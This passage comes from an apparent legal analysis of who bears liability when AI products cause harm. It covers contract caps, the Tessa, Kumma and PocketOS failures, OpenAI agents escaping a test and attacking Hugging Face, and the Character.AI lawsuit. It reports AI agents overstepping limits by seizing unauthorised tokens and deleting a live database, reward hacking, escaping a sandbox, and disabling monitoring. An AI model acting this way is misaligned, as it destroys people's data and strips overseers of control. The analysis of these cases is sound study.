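There is a reasonable commercial argument for the cap. Suppose 1 in 100 customers like the bookkeeping company suffered a $2 million loss each year. A provider that accepted full liability would have to charge every customer another $20,000, raising the current price by a third, before adding anything for legal costs or uncertainty. A customer using the same model to suggest birthday messages would be paying for the bookkeeping company's risk. In its terms, Anthropic calls the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain", and without them the model would presumably cost more.

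The customer also knows much more than the provider about how it uses the model. The provider does not know whether an API request will result in a birthday message or a payment to a supplier, but the bookkeeping company does, and it could have required a human to approve any changed invoice. A company that bears the loss has a strong reason to take that precaution.

Businesses, unlike most consumers, can also negotiate. Unlike OpenAI's standard agreement, the version that the US government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026 does not require the customer to indemnify OpenAI, excludes death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence from the liability cap, and provides refunds for services OpenAI discontinues. Bargaining power only partly explains these changes, because US law already prevents federal agencies from making most open-ended promises to indemnify a supplier. The government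 still accepted a general cap of twelve months' payments, and a start-up spending $60,000 a year is unlikely to negotiate better terms.

The argument from the customer's knowledge is strong when the harm comes from what the customer connected to the model, but much weaker when the cause is inside the model and the provider has already seen signs of it. Anthropic's liability cap applies even to foreseeable damages, as far as the law permits. OpenAI's cap does not protect a party that was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, which is a better rule for a provider that knows about a dangerous fault and does not disclose it. A higher cap for known but undisclosed faults would go further, without making providers insure customers against everything a model might do.

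Insurers have a reason to exclude risks they cannot estimate. If they cover such a risk, they have to charge a very high premium or gamble with the money they hold for other policyholders' claims. But excluding AI altogether leaves policyholders without cover for ordinary accidents in which AI played a minor part.

### People who never signed

A contract generally binds only the parties to it. The tenant who lost her home did not agree to the liability cap in the product company's contract with the model provider, so if the law gives her a claim against the provider, she can sue for the full amount. The same is true of a pedestrian hit by a badly programmed delivery robot or a job applicant rejected by a recruiting tool.

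The contracts do affect who pays in the end. Suppose a court orders the model provider to pay the tenant $100,000. If the product company has agreed to indemnify the provider for claims about its application, the provider can recover the money from that company. But if the company is bankrupt and its insurance excludes AI, the provider bears the loss.

The tenant is worse off if the only company she can successfully sue has no money. An insurance exclusion does not remove her legal claim, but it may mean that nobody can pay it, which is one reason some proposals would make insurance compulsory. She must also show that a particular company was legally responsible. The companies' contracts with one another would help establish who was supposed to do what, but they are usually confidential.

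## Three product failures in which several companies shared control

When a product fails in public, the companies behind it often explain what they knew and who they thought was responsible. These statements are self-interested and sometimes contradict one another, but they are some of the best evidence of who owned a risk, or who assumed somebody else did.

### Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders

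In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, began offering a free chatbot called Tessa. It led users through a prevention programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Psychologists had designed it with NEDA's funding, and a company called Cass ran it.

In 2023 NEDA decided to close its human helpline after the staff voted to unionise. The charity denied that the vote was the reason. It said rising demand on a largely volunteer staff was increasing its legal liability and lengthening waits for help, according to Fortune (2023). Cheddar reported that Tessa would replace many of the helpline's workers.

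That May, Sharon Maxwell published conversations in which Tessa gave her advice on dieting and weight. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, then tested the chatbot. Entrepreneur reported that when she raised problems with body image, it suggested losing weight, and that it told her sustainable weight loss meant cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day. This advice is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down.

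Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the design team, told NPR that the version her team built could not go off the rails. The team had written every answer in advance because, she said, "A.I. isn't ready for this population" (NPR story carried by WYSU, 2023). After reading Maxwell's conversations, she suspected a bug or a newly activated feature that worked like ChatGPT, KSHB reported.

Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, confirmed to NPR that the company had upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a question-and-answer function that used generative AI, so Tessa could compose answers that no psychologist had written. He said NEDA's contract covered the change.

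NEDA's chief executive replied that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it (Michigan Public, 2023). In its statement to Cheddar, NEDA described an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the contract, and both accounts could be true. A contract can give a vendor a general right to upgrade its service, and a customer can sign it without realising that an upgrade might replace the psychologists' answers with a model's.

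The designers had foreseen the risk and wrote the answers themselves because they expected a generative chatbot to be unsafe for these users. Cass knew it had added generative AI but may not have understood why that mattered so much here. Apparently nobody had the job of asking the designers before the upgrade, so nobody owned the risk.

Cass could have switched the feature off, and NEDA could have taken the whole chatbot offline, as it eventually did. Cass had the clearer duty to act first, since NEDA couldn't test for a change it didn't know about. A short notice that Tessa would soon write some of its own answers would probably have led NEDA or the designers to object.

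But NEDA had less of an excuse once it knew about problems with Tessa, and Michigan Public reported that it knew of some months before Maxwell published her conversations. Futurism also points out that NEDA, not Cass, offered Tessa to the public. A charity that puts its name on a service for vulnerable people should follow up complaints about it, even if another company runs the software.

The users who received the advice were the first to bear the consequences. NEDA lost its chatbot just as it was closing its helpline, though its chief executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that the chatbot would probably return.

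### Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

Kumma is a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. FoloToy was therefore the system provider and OpenAI the model provider.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and three other AI toys for a report it published that November. According to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Kumma told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Michigan Public (2025) reported that it also described how to light matches.

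The researchers also asked about sex. When they mentioned "kink", Kumma immediately gave details and asked about the user's own preferences, according to AFP. In conversations of up to an hour, it also explained sexual positions. The researchers accepted that a child would be unlikely to use the word or ask an adult's follow-up questions. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports that they were surprised the bear kept introducing new explicit ideas by itself.

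By 14 November OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, which forbid any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. OpenAI also told Fox Business that these rules apply to every developer using its API, and that it monitors and enforces them (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*).

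FoloToy stopped selling the bear, Kumma. AFP later found on the company's website that the toy was back on sale with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy did not immediately answer AFP's questions.

Kumma's particular conversations were unpredictable, and Frankfurt Kurnit describes the bear as an early illustration of how unpredictably generative AI can behave inside a consumer product. But the general problem was easy to predict. Adults use GPT-4o to talk about almost anything, so a toymaker should expect it to discuss sex and household dangers unless something prevents it. Any testing FoloToy did before selling the bear either missed what PIRG found within an hour or did not lead to a fix.

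OpenAI had foreseen the risk in general terms, since it had a rule against it. Like the use restrictions in standard contracts, the rule made the developer responsible for compliance, so Kumma's risk was formally assigned. But OpenAI relied on a toymaker to comply, and no one seems to have checked that it had done so before the bear reached children.

OpenAI's monitoring evidently did not lead it to suspend FoloToy before PIRG's report, perhaps for innocent reasons. The conversations PIRG described were with adult researchers, and if no child had raised these subjects, OpenAI might have had little to find. Reading every conversation children have with their toys would also seriously invade their privacy.

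A check before launch would avoid both problems. FoloToy presumably instructed the model to speak as a teddy bear, and OpenAI's computers would have received those instructions. OpenAI could look for developers whose instructions suggest a children's toy and ask them for test results. This would cost far less than monitoring every conversation. However, a developer could disguise what it was selling.

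OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access to its model at once but could not keep the bear off the market, because FoloToy could buy a model elsewhere. Switching models also ended whatever monitoring OpenAI had been doing. Only new tests could show whether the new version was safer than the old one. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, welcomed the companies' response but told CNN that AI toys were "still practically unregulated" and that removing one product was far from a systemic fix.

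FoloToy bore the immediate commercial cost, since it lost sales and had to replace its model. OpenAI lost a customer. Parents who already owned the bear had paid for a toy they might no longer want in the house, and a child who followed its advice about matches could have been seriously burned.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X the next day.

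According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud host, Railway, confirmed the deletion and most of the technical details, but Crane is the source for which agent and model were involved. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about its part in the incident when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

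The deletion happened in four steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tries out changes, and ran into a problem with its login details.
2. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to tell Railway to delete a volume, a storage area that turned out to contain the live database.
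4. Railway's API carried out the command immediately, and the backups stored in the same volume disappeared from PocketOS's view as well.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them.

#### The model's choice

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The command the agent sent to Railway is much better evidence of what it did.

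Anthropic had seen similar behaviour two months earlier. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, describes what the model did when Anthropic's own staff used it. In one case, it lacked permission for a task on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so it searched for an access token and used one it had identified as another user's. In another, a process it had started appeared broken, and it shut down all the user's processes instead of just that one. It also destroyed somebody's existing work while taking aggressive action in a code repository.

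Anthropic had also tested the model for destructive actions in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes. It found the model more consistently cautious than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and noticeably safer when instructed to check with the user if uncertain. Anthropic therefore had reason to think it was reducing the problem, but also clear evidence that the problem remained. It could not have known about PocketOS's token or Railway's missing delay.

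The behaviour was also known outside Anthropic. In February, researchers from American universities including MIT, Harvard and Stanford reported that agents with access to files and online accounts had carried out destructive commands, according to Information Age.

#### The product's permissions

Cursor can ask the user before the agent runs a command. In its documentation, Cursor told users that terminal commands needed approval by default, and that they should review every command and never use "Run Everything" mode. It also warned that its list of pre-approved commands was not a security guarantee. Cursor had given much the same advice in October 2025, when it said users who accepted the risk could let the agent run commands without approval.

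Crane does not say which setting PocketOS used. If the default was on, either somebody at PocketOS approved the command or the safeguard failed. If somebody had turned the default off, the company had accepted a risk that Cursor had warned about. Crane says that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules and that Cursor's own instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

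Crane argues that written instructions of this kind can only advise a model, and something outside the model has to enforce them. He is right, and Cursor's documentation partly supports him, because it describes limits on what the agent can do as the main protection. Crane also accuses Cursor of advertising that its guardrails could stop destructive actions when it knew they could fail. He cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025 after an agent deleted files despite instructions to halt.

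More approval requests might not have helped much. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a post for Cursor, Gomes and McPeak point out that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. They also acknowledge that agents on a programmer's own computer often run near credentials and can reach production systems, as was the case at PocketOS.

On 29 May 2026 Cursor started recommending a different default. Under the new setting, known safe commands run immediately, others run in a restricted environment where possible, and a second AI system reviews the rest. Cursor's *Run Modes* does not link the change to PocketOS, and it warns that the reviewer can make mistakes. Cursor's separate protection against deleting files might not have recognised the PocketOS command, which was a web request to another company to delete something.

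#### The host's safeguards

Railway already had a good safeguard against accidental deletion on its website. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway kept the data for 48 hours so the customer could undo the deletion. Deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that automated programs relied on the API to carry out requests without a confirmation step, and the agent's request looked just like one from those programs.

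That explains why Railway didn't ask for confirmation, but not why there was no delay. A host can impose a delay without knowing whether a request comes from a person, a script or an agent, and the delay interrupts none of them. Railway had evidently anticipated that a customer might delete something by mistake, because it had protected its website against that. An older part of its API lacked this protection, which Railway added within days of the incident.

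The companies also disagreed about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full control over a customer's systems. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that its website did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the agent more access than its task required.

Crane and Abdelwahab both have a point. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the live database. But Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains, and most of the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows.

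#### The customer's backups

PocketOS relied on backups that Railway stored in the same volume as the data. Railway documented that wiping a volume would also delete its backups, but Crane says he discovered this too late. The most recent other copy he could find was three months old. He used it to get customers working again and spent the Saturday helping them rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

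Some social media users blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied that he "didn't give it access, it found it". This is a fair answer about intent, but the token was in a file the agent could read. PocketOS could also have kept a recent copy of its database with another company, which would have protected it from anyone's mistakes, including Railway's.

The missing data still existed, because Railway keeps separate backups in another location in case of disasters such as a fire, whether or not a customer asks for them. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On the Sunday, once Cooper took up the case directly, Railway restored the data in 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's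 entire database*). Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete.

#### Who owned the risk

Each of the four companies knew or could have found out about part of this risk. Anthropic knew that the model sometimes took access tokens and acted recklessly, and Cursor knew that users turned off approvals. Railway knew that its API deleted data immediately. PocketOS could have read about how the backups worked and checked what its token could do.

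Nobody seems to have examined the combination of an agent that searches for tokens and a token with full access to an API that cannot undo a deletion. The risk was foreseeable, and its parts had been foreseen. But as with the four hospital systems in Schnurr's example, nobody owned the connections between the parts, even though each part had an owner.

Any of the four companies could have prevented the loss. Railway had the best claim to own the risk of permanent deletion, because a 48-hour delay before deletion protects every customer against careless agents, typing errors and some thieves. Cooper accurately told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API, but that part belonged to Railway. PocketOS should have been responsible for the token and an independent backup, because only it could decide where to keep them. Cursor was responsible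 for making its limits work, and Anthropic for the model's readiness to use credentials that nobody had given it.

The burden on PocketOS and the rental firms was mostly emergency work, and the firms' customers had to wait for their cars. Railway paid for the recovery and the repairs to its API. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but if Railway's and Cursor's terms resemble the ones in the previous section, a liability cap would probably limit any claim. He told ABC News that he would still use AI every day.

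### Who acted first and who had the power to stop it

| Case | Who raised the alarm | First effective response | Who could have prevented it most easily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tessa | A user | NEDA took the chatbot down | Cass, by leaving the generative feature off |
| Kumma | Outside researchers | OpenAI cut off access; FoloToy stopped sales | FoloToy, by testing the bear and fixing it before sale |
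| PocketOS | The customer's founder | Railway restored the data | Railway, by delaying deletions through its API |

In all three cases, the person or group that reported the problem could not fix the product. Maxwell could not change Tessa's answers, PIRG had no control over Kumma, and Crane did not know that the disaster backups existed. Each got a response after going public. That worked for a charity's chatbot and a teddy bear because journalists were interested, but a fault in dull business software might not get the same attention. A private reporting channel would help only if whoever read the reports could stop the product or knew who could.

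The power to stop a product was also different from the power to make it safe. NEDA could remove Tessa, but Cass controlled the software that had produced the bad answers. OpenAI could refuse to supply the model for Kumma, but only FoloToy could decide whether to sell another version. Suspending a customer therefore protects the public only until the customer finds another supplier, unless the original supplier also warns other suppliers or a regulator.

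Who can usefully own a risk depends partly on how quickly the harm happens. Tessa gave bad advice for long enough that NEDA received complaints, so someone assigned to read them could have limited the harm. Nobody could have intervened during the nine seconds at PocketOS. For an agent that acts this quickly, the useful owner is the company that can block an action in advance or undo it afterward, even if it knows nothing about the agent's task.

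One company's fix may not help anyone else. Railway's delay protects only the data its customers keep there. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

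## The Hugging Face break-in: was it foreseeable?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents had not been deployed to customers, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, arguing that the company should have foreseen it. The same dispute over foreseeability is likely to arise when a deployed model harms someone.

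### The test and the attack

OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the open internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They were told to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

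The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that worked together and used complicated hacking methods, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported.

According to OpenAI, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They were trying to raise their score in a way OpenAI had not intended. Researchers call this reward hacking and had known about it for years.

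Hugging Face noticed the attack first, stopped it without OpenAI's help and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

The supply chain was unusually short. OpenAI developed the models, hosted them and designed the test, so no other company could have prevented the escape. Hugging Face could only limit the damage once the agents arrived.

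### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

The complaint relies on two California statutes. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers the community at large.

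Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Barmann also mentions monetary damages (*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026), but the complaint's title does not list them.

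The penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every user who had relied on a misleading statement about safety, the total could be enormous.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to complete a task, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

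Other incidents came to light afterward. The complaint mentions attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign governments' health record databases. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

The dates of these incidents matter more to foreseeability than their number. An escape in June that OpenAI discovered in September counts as a warning in July only if reasonable monitoring would have revealed it at the time. The figure of 80 does not distinguish incidents before the attack from later ones, or minor incidents from serious ones.

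OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

This may be a fair objection to suing only one company, but it doesn't help OpenAI much in arguing that the break-in was unforeseeable. If the labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could hardly have been surprised by it. Following common practice also doesn't prove that a company was careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no reliable radios to receive weather warnings, even though such radios were not standard in the industry.

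*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

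### The kind of harm and its exact course

California has not sued for negligence under either statute, but a company that the agents harmed could bring its own negligence claim. It would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused its loss. Foreseeability is central to negligence law because it affects both how careful OpenAI had to be and which losses it would be liable for.

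US courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not its exact course. In 1974 a drunk driver crashed into a roadside phone booth and injured Charles Bigbee inside it. He sued the companies responsible for the booth, which argued that the accident was unforeseeable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1983), California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find it foreseeable. The companies only had to foresee the general risk that a car would hit the booth, not this particular driver or crash. Another car had hit a booth at the same spot about 20 months earlier.

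The harm must still come from the danger that made the conduct careless. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

Someone suing over the Hugging Face attack should have little trouble meeting this requirement. The main danger of testing hacking agents without their usual filters is that they might hack somebody outside the test, and that is what happened. The harder questions are how likely such an attack seemed beforehand and what precautions the risk justified.

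A well-known formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an escape would cause $20 million in losses, and keeping trained staff watching a test around the clock would cost $100,000. (These figures are invented.)

| Reasonable estimate of the chance of escape | Expected loss | Is the $100,000 precaution worth it? |
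| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2,000 | $10,000 | No |
| 1 in 50 | $400,000 | Yes |

An earlier incident can move a developer from the first row to the second, because a reasonable person who knows about the incident will estimate the danger differently, even if the danger has not changed. Courts rarely have figures this precise, and the formula is mainly a way of organising the argument.

Earlier incidents matter most when the precaution is expensive. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), California's Supreme Court held that a landlord does not have to hire security guards unless violent crime on the property is highly foreseeable. The court said that crime would rarely be that foreseeable without similar earlier incidents. The rule concerns crimes by third parties, but a court could apply similar reasoning to an AI developer.

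### What developers knew before July 2026

| Warning | When | How close it came to the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI warned about AI-powered cyberattacks | Over nearly a decade | It concerned hacking in general, not escapes from tests |
| Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system | April 2026 | A researcher had challenged it to, but it went further than asked |
| OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, the public code library | May 2026 | An escape affected an outsider |
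| OpenAI's agents misused other organisations' resources, according to California | Weeks before the attack | Much the same problem, if the allegation is true |

The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August listed further red flags from press reports. One agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests. People familiar with the company's practices said its tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

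Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. This is limited evidence that the break-in was foreseeable, because someone could predict that criminals would use AI agents without predicting that a developer would lose control of its own. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, gave much more specific evidence, telling KQED that one focus of the job had been what would happen once models could reward-hack their way through the infrastructure around them.

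So at least one person at OpenAI had anticipated this kind of risk, and the company had tried to deal with it by isolating the test. The problem was that whoever had the job of watching for an escape either did not notice it or did not respond in time.

OpenAI's best argument is that nothing on this scale had happened before. Even Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode and a critic of the company, called it "the first very big example". The argument might defeat a claim that OpenAI should have stopped all such tests, a burdensome precaution. It is much less convincing against a claim that OpenAI should have noticed before the victim did that hundreds of its own agents were attacking another company.

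A small company that had run a similar test in June, and whose agents had never tried to leave their environment, might have had a better defence than OpenAI. It could have read about Mythos, but it would not have known what was happening inside OpenAI, so the same attack could have been considerably less foreseeable for it.

### What developers knew afterward

After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, the small company would have lost most of that defence. Any developer testing agents' hacking skills should now expect that the agents might escape and attack an outsider, even if its own models have never done so. It cannot rely on differences in the details, such as the victim being a hospital instead of a software company.

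In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to organisations that deploy agents. They argue that deployers ought to know about the harm agents can cause by taking unauthorised, irreversible actions, because such incidents have been published. In their view, an agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk, and the deployer cannot use it as an excuse. Most of the cases they cite are Australian or English, but the court in *Bigbee* took the same approach to the kind of harm.

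This argument is persuasive for a company that gives an agent broad access to other people's systems, but applying it to every surprise would be a stretch. The Hugging Face attack did not make it easier to foresee that a letting agency's assistant would recognise a tenant's writing, even though both cases involve a model doing something nobody asked for.

Later disclosures also made some precautions look less reliable. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A month later OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Johnson notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A developer that still relies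 on AI monitoring alone will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

But a developer is not automatically negligent because a harm was foreseeable. Suppose a developer runs a hacking test in December 2026. It has outside experts check the test's isolation, keeps staff watching and can shut everything down within a minute. If its agents still escape in an entirely new way and harm another company, the developer might have taken reasonable care, and the victim would then bear its own loss.

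### Blaming the AI

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that it was "quite mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from escaping liability by arguing that the agents, and not the company, had chosen to attack. But the law still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, so OpenAI could argue that it was not careless because it had no good reason to expect the agents to attack.

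AB 316 makes it harder for the provider of a deployed model, the fine-tuner and the company using the product to blame the software. They can still blame each other, and the law does not specify which of them should have managed the risk.

### Negligence as the main rule for developers

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence should be the main basis for suing developers of general-purpose models, which he calls foundation models. Many legal scholars prefer other rules, such as strict liability, which would make a developer pay even if it had been careful. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits these models better because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and takes more account of the benefits that risky work brings to people other than the developer.

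Negligence also suits this case better than product liability because nobody had sold the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Product liability law is built around products that reach customers, and Ramakrishnan lists a developer's internal use of its own models among the areas the law does not cover well.

But ordinary negligence law would leave gaps, and he proposes two changes:

- Courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a person would in committing a serious wrong.
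- If a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate safety expectations, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

Both proposals could help a victim like Hugging Face. Its losses may consist largely of staff time and repairs, and US negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses. A person who broke into a company's servers would probably be committing a crime, so the attack seems to fit the first proposal. The second would help because the best evidence of how OpenAI ran the test is in OpenAI's own records. The jury could still decide that OpenAI had been careful.

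Ramakrishnan himself raises an objection to relying on liability. A developer that investigates a new risk creates evidence that it knew about the risk, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage it from looking for risks and publishing what it finds. He considers this especially worrying because society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks.

In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta cites the company's admission that it lost control more than 80 times and its October report about agents disabling monitoring. This illustrates the problem, because a developer with poorer records would have had less to admit.

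Negligence law partly answers the objection, because it covers what a company should have known as well as what it did know. A developer that deliberately avoids looking for risks can be negligent for that reason alone. But a victim may find it very hard to prove what a proper investigation would have discovered. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check, before harm occurs, how developers investigate and reduce risks.

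### Why SB 53 missed the incident

A legal duty to report incidents would give developers less room to stay quiet. California already has one in SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. (The EU's Code of Practice has a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.)

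According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the attack apparently did neither. KQED also reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not an escape or an attack on another company. A regulator could argue that the exclusion should not apply once agents leave the test, but would still have to show that the deception greatly increased catastrophic risk.

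It is sensible to exclude some test results from the reporting duty, because developers test models to provoke dangerous behaviour. Having to report every success would give the state too many reports to handle and might discourage testing. But this reason no longer holds when the behaviour affects somebody outside the company. A rule that required a report whenever a model under test gained access to an outsider's systems would not affect ordinary tests.

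Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work is not finished. Even a wider duty to report would not necessarily warn other developers, because the reports go to the state, not the public. An incident makes a risk foreseeable to other developers only if they hear about it. They heard about this one because the victim detected the attack and published its own account five days before OpenAI came forward.

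## Character.AI and Google: can a technology supplier be liable for a customer's product?

A single company developed, hosted and tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Liability is harder to assign when one company supplies technology and another builds the product that harms somebody. A Florida mother raised this issue when she sued Google over Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters.

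Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations that Sewell became addicted to the app within months and had romantic and sexual conversations with chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that his therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. She also alleged that the app was rated for ages 12 and over, did not confirm users' ages, and offered many characters that insisted they were real people.

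Garcia claimed that the app was a defective product and that the defendants had been negligent, failed to warn parents, and deceived users. She also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies.

### Google's part in the technology

While working at Google, Shazeer and De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA. According to the complaint, they asked to release it to the public in 2021 and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to what such a model wrote. The two left that November to found Character Technologies and launched their chatbot about a year later.

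In May 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying Character Technologies with specialised chips in exchange for a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). In August 2024, six months after Sewell's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire both founders.

Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google". Google denied this. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) reports that a Google spokesman called the companies "entirely separate" and said Google had not made the app or any part of it. The 2024 licence does not settle the dispute, because in that deal Character Technologies licensed its technology to Google, and only after the boy had died.

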